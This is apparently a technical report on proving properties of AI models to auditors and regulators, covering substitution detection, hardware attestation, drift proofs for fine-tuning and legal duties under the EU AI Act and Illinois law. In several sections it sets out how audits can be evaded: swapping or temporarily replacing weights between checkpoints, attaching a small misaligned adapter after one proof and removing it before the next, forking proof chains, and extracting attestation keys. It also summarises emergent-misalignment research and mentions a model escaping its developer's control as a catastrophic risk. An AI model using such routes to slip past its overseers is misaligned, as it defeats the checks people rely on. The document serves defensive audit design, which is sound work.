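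When the server ran the right model, Llama 3 70B, in 16-bit arithmetic, the distance exceeded 0.1 for 0.017% of tokens. This rose to 1.7% in 8-bit arithmetic and to 11% when the server ran the 8-billion-parameter version instead. With thresholds that should wrongly flag at most one honest response in 100,000, the test flagged 42% to 99% of responses from a substitute model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of responses computed in 8-bit arithmetic.

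A test that detects a substituted model only 42% of the time needs about 710 checks, instead of the 300 a perfect test needs, for a 95% chance of catching a provider that swaps the model on 1% of requests. Guo and colleagues assume that the provider cheats on at least 10% of requests and wants to save money. They exclude providers willing to spend extra on deception, although a provider that cheats to avoid refusals is more likely to be of this kind.

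Recording the scores slows the server by 1% or less, but producing the proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as generating the answer. The prototype produces the proof inside a protected area of an Intel processor, so it depends on trusted hardware, although Guo and colleagues describe their framework as working without it. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the protected area but would take much more computation.

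### Testing with text alone

An auditor who has the advertised model's weights can check for substitution without the provider's help. This is difficult because honest providers use different temperatures (the setting that controls how random the answers are), discourage repetition to different degrees, and add their own instructions to prompts, usually without disclosing any of this.

*API-TAIL* (2026) distinguishes a provider's settings from partial model substitution by how each affects a batch of responses. Settings make all the responses somewhat more or less likely under the advertised model, while partial substitution adds a few that are very unlikely. The method finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the responses that are still very unlikely at that temperature. It compares the count with a threshold from honest runs under 16 to 19 different configurations.

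The false-alarm rate was never above 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. The table shows how often 200 requests exposed a provider that substituted 10% of its responses.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Requests | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | Short answers, fixed settings | 33% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | Ordinary use | 69% |
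| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | Ordinary use | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Ordinary use | About 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Ordinary use | About 100% |

An audit costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes a few minutes on a GPU. It easily detects a substitute from another model family, but it can miss the previous version of the same model, which may be the substitute that lacks the proved property. Customers can't run the audit on a model whose weights are secret.

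### Checking a few paths through the network

Anchuri and colleagues' protocol has a provider prove much less than the whole computation. It starts from a public Merkle commitment to the weights and then runs as follows:

1. The server runs the model and commits to the execution trace, which is the list of all activations.
2. The client picks a random neuron in the output layer. The server opens that neuron's activation, the activations that feed into it, and the weights that connect them.
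3. The client checks that the neuron's activation follows from these values.
4. The client picks one of the neurons that feed into it and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input.

Checking single neurons at random would be weaker than checking a path, because two models often have similar activations in early layers and differ mainly in later ones. A path always includes the later layers, and it ends at the input, which the client already knows.

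Anchuri and colleagues compared their protocol with zkLLM on the same computer, using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

| | Path checks | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Proving | 5.8 ms to commit to the trace, plus 0.007 ms per opening | 388 s |
| Verification | 12 ms | 2.4 s |
| Proof size | About 3.4 MB | 183 KB |

The speed comes from a weaker guarantee, called other-model soundness. It covers the case where a server runs a different model and commits to that model's true activations. It assumes that models with sufficiently different outputs also have different activations, and that a random path is likely to reveal the difference. No theorem establishes these assumptions for real networks, so the evidence is experimental. On 25 short texts, the chat version of Llama 2 and its base model differed measurably in every block of layers, although their weights differ by only about 5%.

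A dishonest server could also invent a trace. Anchuri and colleagues tried to construct false traces by gradient descent, the method used in training, and none came close to passing in about 3.5 million path checks. But they acknowledge that a server can falsify one neuron in a layer of N and compute everything after it correctly, in which case a single path finds the false neuron with probability only 1/N. Many of this model's layers have 4,096 neurons, so a 95% chance of finding it would take about 12,300 paths.

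More paths also reveal more weights, because each path opens all the weights leading into one neuron per layer. If every neuron in a layer is equally likely to be on the path, the client's chance of finding one false neuron equals the share of that layer's weights the client can expect to learn. The 12,300 paths would disclose about 95% of the layer's weights, whether the client requested the paths for one answer or collected them over thousands of answers.

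The current protocol is therefore unsuitable for secret weights. Anchuri and colleagues suggest proving the path checks in zero knowledge, which should take much less computation than proving the whole network, but they have not built this version. The client also has to pick the path live, because Fiat–Shamir would let the server retry until the path missed the false neuron.

### Hardware that reports what it runs

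A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor. It encrypts a program's memory and isolates the program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. It can also produce an attestation, a signed report of the software it loaded:

1. The chip hashes the software when it starts.
2. The chip signs the hash with a secret key, which the manufacturer certifies.
3. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of software it has reviewed.

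*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this protection extends to GPUs. The processor and the GPUs encrypt the traffic between them, and each GPU releases its keys only after the attestation passes.

The hash covers the software present at launch, but the weights may be loaded later, so the reviewed software has to recompute C from the weights it loads and stop if the result does not match. Customers also need an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area. Without one, the developer could show them a report from a machine running the reviewed software and answer their queries from another.

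This method covers every response and works with ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Guo and colleagues cite an overhead of about 20% on NVIDIA's H100. But the auditor has to trust the chip manufacturers, the software inside the protected area, and whoever has physical access to the machine.

Physical access became a practical concern in 2025, when researchers published TEE.fail and Battering RAM, two attacks that use a device placed between a server's memory and its motherboard. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that current server chips always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so an attacker can learn secrets from the encrypted traffic. According to The Hacker News (2025), the TEE.fail device costs less than $1,000, and the researchers extracted signing keys from fully updated machines. Someone with such a key can sign a report for software that never ran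 in a protected area, and the researchers say this also defeats NVIDIA's GPU protection.

SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix, and Sakurai says a real fix would require new memory encryption hardware. An attacker may not need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret of an older AMD server processor.

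Physical attacks matter more in an audit than in ordinary cloud computing. A cloud customer usually wants protection from other customers and from the provider's software, and can hope that nobody tampers with the machines. In an audit, the developer under suspicion may own the building where the machines are kept, and so could tamper with them. *PAL\*M* (2026), a system that uses this hardware to attest properties of generative models, does not cover physical attacks.

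Sakurai proposes that the organisation running a data centre sign each processor's identity number, so that a verifier can confirm where a machine belongs. The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds. It stops an outsider from passing off a machine at home as one in a guarded data centre, but it doesn't help if the organisation is cheating. Attestation is therefore better evidence when the developer rents its machines from a company with no stake in the audit's result. A developer could also attest every response and prove a few hundred chosen at random, so that a stolen signing key alone wouldn't be enough to cheat.

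### The weights are only part of the system

Even a perfect link between C and the server covers only the weights. Suppose the hospital's software labels every patient with a score above 0.5 as high risk. If someone raises the threshold to 0.7, a patient with a score of 0.6 changes from high risk to low risk, but the weights and the commitment stay the same.

A language model has many more such settings, including the temperature T. Suppose a model is about to answer a dangerous request, and its scores are 3 for the token that starts a refusal and 0 for the token that starts to comply. The probability of complying is 1/(1 + e^(3/T)), which is 0.2% at T = 0.5, 4.7% at T = 1 and 18% at T = 2. A developer could prove a low failure rate at T = 0.5 and then serve the model at T = 2.

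Changes of this kind also happen by accident. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen. It went unnoticed for weeks and, among other effects, put Thai and Chinese characters in answers to English prompts. The bug was in the serving software, so a commitment to the weights would not have exposed it.

A developer can commit to much of the surrounding system too:

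| Part of the system | What the developer can commit to | What it would have to prove for each response |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions (the system prompt) | A hash of the text | The model's input starts with this text |
| Sampling settings | The settings and the rule for random numbers | Each token follows from the scores, settings and random numbers |
| Filters, and routers that choose between models | Their weights and rules | Each filter or router gave the stated result |
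| Retrieved documents | A Merkle root of the collection | The documents are in the collection and the search selected them correctly |
| Memory of earlier conversations | A new hash after each conversation | The model received the latest version |
| Tools | The code of the developer's own tools | The tools ran correctly and the model received their results |

The developer can hash all these values together with C to get one commitment to the whole configuration. A hidden system prompt could still tell the model to ignore its safety training, even if the developer has committed to it, so the property proof has to cover the same configuration. To prove a test score, the developer has to run every test prompt with the committed instructions, settings and filters.

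Documents and memory are harder to cover because they change with use. A model may refuse a request in an empty conversation but comply after reading a web page that contains hidden instructions. The developer can commit to its own document collection but not to future web content. At best, the developer can keep a signed record of what each outside service returned.

A tool can also be another model. Suppose the committed model sends difficult requests to an outside model and copies the reply into its answer. The inference proof would be valid because the committed weights did output the answer, but the content would come from a model that nobody had audited.

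## What does a proof at one checkpoint say about the time until the next?

Suppose the hospital proves on 1 March that its model is robust, and proves it again on 1 April. Each proof covers only the weights behind one commitment, so neither shows which weights the hospital was using on 15 March. Both proofs would still be valid if the hospital had served an untested model for most of March and restored the old weights on the 31st.

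The temperature controller u = −kx is stable for k between 0.2 and 2.2. If k = 1 at two consecutive checkpoints, its developer can prove stability at both. Both proofs would still be valid if the developer used k = 0.1 for 25 steps in between, even though a deviation of 10 would grow to more than 100 in that time.

When k moves gradually from one stable value to another, every value on the way is stable too. Networks don't have this convenient property. Take a network with the margin

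ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x) − 0.5

for x between 0.8 and 1. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, the margin is x − 0.5, which is at least 0.3. With w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1 it is the same, because the two neurons have only changed places. Halfway between, both weights are 0 and the margin is −0.5. A developer that moved the weights in a straight line from the first setting to the second would pass both audits and serve a failing model in the middle.

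Weights can change between two proofs for several reasons:

- Fine-tuning: the developer trains the model further on new examples. With LoRA, the original weights stay as they were, so a commitment to them still matches while the model behaves differently.
- Continual learning: the model keeps learning new tasks while in use. Training on a new task can damage its performance on earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.
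- A temporary swap: the server loads other weights for a while and then restores the proved ones.

Checks on live responses can expose all three, because the responses no longer come from the weights behind C. But these checks can't distinguish an honest update from a dishonest one. To update its model without repeating the whole property proof, a developer needs a further premise to show that the new weights also have the property.

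### How a margin survives a change

One such premise limits both the size of the weight change and the network's sensitivity to it. Suppose that, for every input in the region, a weight change of size d moves each output by at most L·d. L is a Lipschitz constant for changes to the weights, unlike the earlier one, which was for changes to the input.

The margin is the difference between two outputs. At worst, the winning score falls by L·d and the other score rises by L·d, so the margin falls by at most 2L·d. A margin of m therefore survives any change with

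d < m/(2L).

For example, if m is 2 and L is 10, the weights can move by any amount less than 0.1. The developer would prove m and L once, at the checkpoint, and then prove only a drift bound for each update.

The two-neuron network from the section on certificates shows the rule at work. With all four of its weights written out, its margin is

1.5 − v₁·ReLU(w₁x) − v₂·ReLU(w₂x)

for x between −1 and 1, where v₁ = v₂ = w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. The smallest margin is 0.5. Now let each weight move by up to δ, with δ below 1. The sign of w₁ and w₂ can't change, so for positive x only the first neuron is active, and its contribution is at most (1 + δ)². The same holds for negative x and the second neuron. The margin is therefore at least

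1.5 − (1 + δ)²,

which stays non-negative as long as δ is at most √1.5 − 1, or about 0.22. The limit is exact. If v₁ and w₁ both rise to 1.23, the margin at x = 1 is about −0.01.

A sensitivity bound gives nearly the same answer. The margin falls by at most 2δ + δ², which is no more than 2.25δ while δ is below 0.25. Dividing 0.5 by 2.25 again gives about 0.22. The 2.25 bounds the change in the margin itself, not in each output, so it doesn't need to be doubled.

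### Why the rule fails in deep networks

The bound works well for this network because a change to one weight passes through only one more layer. In a deep network, the change passes through many layers, and each can enlarge it.

Consider a network with 20 layers that can each double the length of a vector, and an input of length 1. If the first layer's matrix changes by an amount of size d, that layer's output moves by at most d, and the other 19 layers can enlarge the difference to 2¹⁹·d, or 524,288·d. A margin of 1 is then guaranteed to survive only if d is below one millionth. In a quantised network with a scaling factor of 100, the smallest possible weight change is 0.01, about 10,000 times too large, so the rule would permit no update.

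As with changes to the input, the real effect of a change is usually far smaller than the bound. But the auditor needs a bound that holds for every permitted change, including one the developer designed to cause harm.

*Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) derives worst-case bounds of this kind on the margin between two classes, for changes to one, several or all layers. It also proposes a training method to help networks tolerate such changes better. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) calls these bounds imprecise because they assume the worst change in each layer, and gives a formula for the smallest change that breaks a margin. That formula also relies on a Lipschitz constant for the weights.

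### Certifying a whole region of weights

Instead of multiplying sensitivities, the developer can look for a region of weights in which every point has the property. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, do this with a box, which gives each weight its own interval. The method has four steps:

1. The developer starts with a box around the current weights.
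2. For each test example, it computes the lowest and highest value every neuron can take while the weights vary within the box. These intervals give a lower bound on the model's accuracy anywhere in the box.
3. It enlarges the box by gradient descent for as long as that bound stays above an agreed threshold.
4. After any later training step, it moves each weight that has left its interval back to the nearest end.

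If a weight's interval runs from 0.8 to 1.1 and training proposes 1.3, the developer uses 1.1. The guarantee doesn't depend on the new data or the training algorithm, so it holds even if somebody has poisoned the data. Checking a finished set of intervals takes at most about four times as long as running the model on the test examples.

A model that learns several tasks gets one box for each, and its weights have to stay in the overlap. If one task allows a weight to range from 0.8 to 1.1 and another allows 0.9 to 1.4, the weight has to stay between 0.9 and 1.1. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022) introduced boxes for this purpose because regions of arbitrary shape make the problem NP-hard, while the overlap of boxes is another box. As the model learns more tasks, the overlap can only shrink, which leaves less room to learn.

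The certificate covers average accuracy on a sample, so it also needs an allowance for chance. For N independent examples and a permitted error probability β, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues subtract √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) from the permitted error rate. With 10,000 examples and β = 0.05, the allowance is 1.2 percentage points. Certifying an error rate below 5% therefore requires the worst error rate in the box to be at most 3.8% on the sample. The developer should not use the same examples to choose the box, since a box fitted to them could look safer than it is.

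Depth is a problem here too, because the intervals widen from layer to layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that early layers can end up almost unable to change. In their test with ResNet18, an image classifier, they trained the whole network on the first task and only its final layer afterwards.

Robustness would be harder to certify than accuracy because the inputs would vary as well as the weights. Separate intervals failed on the two-neuron network even with fixed weights, so a region certificate would need something like CROWN's linear bounds.

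A developer could hide both the weights and the box. It would commit to the box, prove once in zero knowledge that every point in the box has the property, and then prove for each new checkpoint that every weight lies in its interval. For PANDA's largest test networks, each checkpoint proof would take about 2.9 million pairs of range checks and no matrix products.

Proofs that the weights were in the box on 1 March and on 1 April don't show that they were in it on 15 March. To rule out a departure between those dates, the auditor needs evidence about every update, such as an attestation that the server's software pulls each weight back into its interval before loading it. The box helps here because the software can enforce a simple rule about numbers without testing the model's behaviour.

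### Reusing a certificate

A small update might also leave most of an old certificate valid. When an exact verifier splits a problem into cases by which neurons are active, many of the cases are impossible. In the two-neuron network, for example, h₁ and h₂ can't both be active.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a verifier that records these impossible combinations and skips them when it later answers a narrower version of the same question about the same network. This made it up to 1.9 times as fast. The method doesn't carry over directly to changed weights. If w₂ changes from −1 to −0.9, the combination is still impossible, but if it changes to 0.1, both neurons are active for every positive x. After an update, the verifier has to recheck each recorded combination before using it.

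Reusing an old certificate would save almost no time in a system such as PANDA, where the developer spends far less time finding a certificate than proving that it is correct. Even if it eliminated the search, the developer would still have to prove every step again with the new weights. Reuse could help more with an exact verifier, whose search can take much longer than the check.

### Proving that a fine-tuned model stayed close

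Shang and Chen (2026) address the remaining premise, the drift bound, in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*. In their setting, a provider publishes a commitment to base weights W₀, and another company fine-tunes them to W* and commits to the result. The company then proves in zero knowledge that the difference Δ = W* − W₀ obeys an agreed limit. The limit can differ between weight matrices and takes one of three forms.

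The first restricts the size of Δ. The protocol multiplies every entry of Δ by a random sign, +1 or −1, and adds the results. The developer commits to this sum and proves that it lies below a threshold, then repeats this with new signs. A large Δ tends to give large sums, so the auditor learns something about the size of Δ without seeing any entry.

A limit on rank suits LoRA, where Δ is a product of two thin matrices. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of column-times-row products that add up to it. Take

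Δ = (2, 4; 3, 6),

with the semicolon separating the rows. It has rank 1, since it is the column (2, 3) times the row (1, 2). The protocol turns the entries into coefficients of a polynomial in X and Y, here 2 + 4Y + 3X + 6XY, which factors into (2 + 3X)(1 + 2Y). For rank r, the polynomial is a sum of r such products. The developer commits to the factors, and the auditor checks the equation at one random point. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, a false claim passes with probability below 2⁻²⁴³.

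Rounding can make this proof fail by raising the rank of the matrix. For example, the column (1, 1.3) times the row (1, 1.3) gives a rank-1 matrix with entries 1, 1.3, 1.3 and 1.69. Multiplying these by 10 and rounding gives 10, 13, 13 and 17, a matrix of rank 2 because 10 × 17 = 170 but 13 × 13 = 169. An honest developer therefore has to quantise the two thin matrices first and keep their product exact.

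The third limit is on the number of changed weights. The developer commits to a list Δ′ with at most k non-zero entries and proves that W* − W₀ and Δ′ have the same random weighted sum. If the two differ anywhere, their sums match with probability only 1/p, where p is the number of elements in the field. The proof hides which weights changed.

The paper exists in versions with different measurements:

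| | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Transformer with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Proof size | 1.7 MB | 3.8 MB |
| Time to verify | 10.5 ms | 310 ms |
| Time to prove | 6.2 minutes | 8.2 minutes |

The GPT-2 prototype only simulates its polynomial commitments, so these are not timings of a complete proof system. The two columns are also hard to reconcile, because the work of committing to a model grows in proportion to its size, yet the larger model has about 56 times as many parameters and takes only a third longer to prove.

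### A test of the norm proof

The rank and sparsity proofs rest on standard facts about polynomials and random sums. The norm proof has a serious flaw. For m sums, Shang and Chen set the threshold at

τ = ε·√(2·ln(2m/δ)),

where ε is the permitted size of Δ and δ is the permitted probability of error. With m = 40 and δ = 0.005, τ is about 4.4ε.

If an update is diffuse, meaning that it changes many weights by similar amounts, each sum roughly follows a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the size of Δ, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An update of size 1.5ε exceeds the threshold only when a sum lands more than 4.4/1.5 = 2.93 standard deviations from zero. This happens with probability 0.34%, so the chance that at least one of 40 sums does so is

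1 − 0.9966⁴⁰ ≈ 13%.

Shang and Chen report that their test rejected 498 of 500 such updates, or 99.6%. The stated threshold can't produce that result.

| Size of a diffuse update | Chance of rejection with 40 sums |
|---|---|
| ε | 0.04% |
| 1.5ε | 13% |
| 2ε | 68% |
| 3ε | 99.8% |

An update to a single weight is even harder to detect, because every sum then equals plus or minus the change to that weight. A developer could change the weight by 4.4ε and pass every time.

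The error is in the proof of soundness. Shang and Chen start from a correct inequality, which states that sums much larger than the size of Δ are rare. To catch an oversized update, they need to show that sums above the threshold are common. They reverse the inequality in the paper's appendix to get this result, but it doesn't follow.

The protocol also includes the random signs in its public parameters, so the developer knows them before it commits to W*. Forty sums impose only 40 equations on the 589,824 entries of a 768-by-768 matrix, so a developer that knows the signs can choose a very large update for which all 40 sums are zero. To prevent this, the auditor has to draw the signs after the commitment, or the developer has to derive them from a hash of the commitment.

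Both faults have remedies. The average of the 40 squared sums estimates the squared size of Δ. If the threshold on this average is set to wrongly reject a diffuse update of size ε only 0.5% of the time, it would catch one of size 1.5ε about 88% of the time, and using more sums would make the test more accurate. Alternatively, sum-check can prove the exact sum of the squared entries of Δ, and one range check then compares that sum with ε². The entries also need range checks so that the sum can't wrap around in the field.

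Shang and Chen also claim that short proofs require structure such as low rank. Their theorem covers statistical proofs, which must resist a prover with unlimited computing power, and it leaves out commitments. The verifier in this setting sees both sets of weights, so it could count the differences itself without a proof. The argument for the theorem also requires one party to compute a proof from two lists when it holds only one of them.

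Even a correct theorem of this kind would not apply to the systems discussed here, which are sound only against provers with limited computing power. These systems can give short proofs for any drift limit that a circuit can check. They don't need structure to do this, though it may reduce the developer's work. Shang and Chen's comparison includes one such short proof, which is 192 bytes long and made with Groth16, a widely used proof system.

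### Small updates add up

Limiting the size of each update does not limit their total. Suppose five updates to the two-neuron network each raise v₁ and w₁ by 0.05. Each update is well within the safe distance of 0.22, but together they raise both weights to 1.25, which lowers the margin at x = 1 to −0.06.

The ranks of successive updates can add up in the same way. GPT-2's attention layers contain 768-by-768 matrices. Any matrix of that size is the sum of 96 matrices of rank 8, since 96 × 8 = 768. A developer allowed to make one rank-8 update a day can therefore replace such a matrix with any other in 96 days, while proving every day that it kept to the limit.

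The remedy is to measure drift from a fixed reference checkpoint instead of from the previous version. The auditor keeps the commitment to the last checkpoint with a property proof, and every later drift proof refers to that commitment. When the drift approaches the limit, the developer proves the property again for the current checkpoint, which becomes the new reference.

Only the norm limit works with the transfer rule. A rank limit permits a rank-1 update of any size, and a sparsity limit permits adding a million to a single weight. A policy that uses either one also needs a limit on the size of the update before the margin from one checkpoint can be applied to later weights.

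The limit, ε, is awkward to choose. Shang and Chen suggest running ordinary fine-tuning several times and setting ε at two to three times the largest normal drift. If ε is set at three times that drift and the flawed threshold is used, a diffuse update 5.5 times the normal size would have a 50% chance of passing.

### Small updates can change behaviour

Shang and Chen say that their proofs don't certify behaviour. They argue that the limits still help because inserting a backdoor or removing safety training typically takes a larger, higher-rank or more widespread change than ordinary fine-tuning.

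Research on emergent misalignment weakens this argument. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Edward Turner and colleagues then produced the same effect with a single adapter of rank 1, the lowest rank an update can have. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this adapter has only 8,192 numbers.

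Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter model. They trained it on risky financial advice, then asked it eight harmless questions 50 times each and had a second model score the answers. The share of misaligned answers rose sharply as soon as this training began. Any rank limit that permits fine-tuning at all would have permitted this update.

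A low-rank change to a model can still be large. Rao and colleagues gave the rank-1 adapter a scaling factor of 256, which enlarges its effect on the model, so a strict norm limit might have ruled it out. Their results are stronger evidence against rank limits than against norm limits.

Rao and colleagues themselves doubt that the effect is robust. At first, training on 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model permanently, so that further bad advice no longer affected it. They then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they used answers of similar length, they could misalign the model again after realigning it.

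If the length of the training answers can decide whether a model becomes misaligned, an auditor can learn little about an update's effect from its size. Rao and colleagues also tracked how the adapter's direction changed during training, and found no pattern that reliably matched the model's behaviour.

Proving the property again after the update could also miss the change. The misaligned models showed no strong sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, because their misalignment appears mainly in answers to harmless questions. A proved score on that benchmark could therefore have looked acceptable both before and after the update.

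In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), each misaligned rank-32 adapter took about 20 to 75 minutes to train on one GPU. A developer audited monthly could train and attach one the day after a proof, then detach it the day before the next.

### Proving every update, or a chain of them

The most direct way to cover updates is to make a new property proof for each one before the server loads it. This is practical for models that change rarely. At the prices given earlier, proving a test of a 32-billion-parameter model on 3,000 prompts costs about $190, so proving it for daily updates would cost about $70,000 a year. Proving the same test at each of 100,000 training steps would cost $19 million.

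Frequent updates also give a developer more chances to pass by luck. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 prompts without a failure. If the developer submits a slightly different version of this model every day, about 18 will pass in a year. The auditor therefore has to count rejected versions too, and set a stricter test when there are many.

Drift proofs take much less computation than repeated tests of this kind, but they do little to extend a test score to a later checkpoint. The transfer rule requires a margin for every input in question and a usable L, and a test score provides neither, since even a small change to the weights can change a whole answer.

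A recursive proof links the updates into a chain. It is a proof that includes the checking of an earlier proof. For update number t, the developer proves that:

- it knows weights W_t that open the new commitment C_t and weights W_{t−1} that open the previous one;
- a permitted update leads from W_{t−1} to W_t;
- it has a valid proof of the same kind for C_{t−1}.

The third condition covers all the earlier updates, so the auditor has to check only the latest proof, whose size need not grow with the length of the chain. This requires the developer to prove the verifier's own computation at every link. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) aims at a guarantee about such a history, with a system that proves that a released model came from public starting weights through a declared training programme and a committed dataset.

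A developer can fork a chain of updates by making two different updates to the same checkpoint. They can then extend both chains with valid proofs, show one to the auditor and serve the model from the other. The commitments in a chain also carry no dates. To fix both problems, the developer has to publish each C_t in a public log when it takes effect, and the checks on live responses have to use the latest entry.

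How well a chain of proofs works depends on the statement being proved. A compute limit is ideal because each link only adds an exact number to the running total, so the developer never has to return to earlier steps. Limits on the number of updates or training examples work the same way.

A counter can also track a margin, but only by assuming the worst case for each update. The two-neuron network's counter starts at 0.5 and falls by 2.25δ for each update of size δ. An update of 0.05 lowers it by about 0.11, so the fifth one exhausts it. This is accurate if all five updates raise the same weights. But if the developer raises the weights one day and lowers them the next, the true margin keeps returning to 0.5 while the counter falls just as fast. Measuring the distance from the reference checkpoint avoids this problem, but L is still huge in a deep network.

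After an update, a behavioural property such as a failure rate cannot be calculated from its old value and the size of the change, because it depends on all the weights and on how they respond to each prompt. A chain of proofs can show exactly how a model came to have its present weights, but the developer still has to run a new test on them, with prompts it has not seen before, and the auditor still has to confirm that the server uses those weights.

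## Which regulatory claims could such proofs support now?

A regulator would use a proof as evidence for a claim that a law, contract or treaty requires. The table lists five such claims.

| Claim | Proof available | Largest scale shown | Assumption that carries most weight | What the auditor must still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is robust at listed inputs | PANDA, with one proof per input | 2.9 million parameters, timed without the zero-knowledge components | Rounding in the certificate is harmless, and the server uses the same arithmetic as the proof | Choose the inputs and distances, and check which model is in use |
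| The model reaches a stated score on a test set | Inference proofs and a count | 401 billion parameters for one-token answers (FlashProve); 32 billion for whole answers, without hiding the weights (Sable) | The prompts resemble real use, and the developer did not know them when it committed | Draw the prompts, check the grader and count failed attempts |
| A fine-tuned model stays within a declared distance of its base | Shang and Chen's drift proofs | 7 billion parameters, as reported | Changes within the limit are harmless | Set the limit, replace the flawed size test and test the behaviour again |
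| Training used less computation than a threshold | A design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, not yet built | Single fine-tuning steps at 13 billion parameters (VeriLoRA) | The developer declared all the computation | Install a device on the cables, check the starting weights and look for undeclared chips |
| The model will not cause serious harm | None | None | A test score can stand in for harm | Make the whole assessment |

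### The claims beside legal duties

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Systems that score people's creditworthiness are high-risk, and so are many medical devices, probably including the hospital's model. In July 2026, an amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

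A PANDA proof could support a robustness claim under the Act, but someone would first have to decide how large a change the model must withstand, because the Act does not specify this. The Act also requires a system to perform consistently throughout its life, but each proof covers only one checkpoint.

Test scores fit the Act better, because the provider of a high-risk system must state its accuracy in the instructions for use, and a proof could confirm that figure for a given test set. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. A provider could prove that it ran an attack program faithfully, but the auditor would still have to judge the program's quality. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to test such models itself and to fine their providers.

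Illinois enacted an AI safety law in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the only state law that requires an independent audit of large frontier developers. The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. DLA Piper (2026) finds the law otherwise very similar to California's and New York's.

The version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed requires each large developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. A developer that set a numerical limit on change could use a drift proof to show that an update stayed below the limit. But a small update can change behaviour a great deal, so a numerical limit could let the developer skip a disclosure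 that the public needs.

### Training compute below a threshold

Both laws use training compute to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations in Illinois and about 10²⁵ in the EU. Llama 3.1, at 3.8 × 10²⁵, falls between the two. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that enforcement of the EU threshold relies on developers' self-reports.

The Illinois definition counts the compute used in the original training run and in all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The proposed compute proof covers only pre-training, so it couldn't establish the total even if someone built it.

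A compute proof also has to cover where the starting weights came from. Suppose a developer secretly trains a model for 9 × 10²⁵ operations, commits to the result as W₀, and then proves a further run of 2 × 10²⁵. Every step in the proof is correct, and the counter ends well below 10²⁶, but the model took 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations to train. To prevent this, the auditor can require the developer to generate W₀ from a public random number and prove that it did so.

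### "This model will not cause serious harm"

The Illinois bill defines serious harm more exactly than most safety claims do. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage. The model must contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
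- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

The numbers 50 and $1 billion refer to events in the world, so a range check alone can't evaluate them. A circuit would have to model what people do with the AI's answers. The definition also excludes information that anyone could find in a similar form elsewhere, so the circuit would also need a record of what is already public.

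Developers can still prove narrower statements they make about risk. The bill forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. If a developer announces that its model refused 99.9% of a set of dangerous requests, it could prove that figure. The announcement could still mislead if the requests were easy to refuse.

### What the laws allow auditors to see

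Neither the AI Act nor the audit provisions of the Illinois bill mention zero-knowledge proofs. The AI Act's recitals mention cryptographic methods for proving where content came from, which is a different problem. The closest provision in the Illinois bill requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format so that others can verify claims about the model more easily.

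Proofs could serve as supporting evidence under both laws. An Illinois auditor has to follow generally accepted auditing standards and describe the information it reviewed, which could include a proof. But auditors have no settled standard for judging one. Balan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no standard for zero-knowledge proofs was in wide use, although the Internet Engineering Task Force had drafts and ZKProof was working on others. They also knew of no general standard for distributing proofs, only standards within particular systems such as blockchains.

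An Illinois auditor also has less need for secrecy-preserving methods, because the bill gives it access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. The developer can still protect its secrets by making the auditor work on its premises, restricting note-taking and forbidding copying.

The EU rules protect the weights more. When an outside body assesses a high-risk system, it may examine the trained model's parameters only if other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. A property proof could become one of those means. For example, an assessor that accepted a proof of robustness at 10,000 inputs might not need to ask the hospital for its weights.

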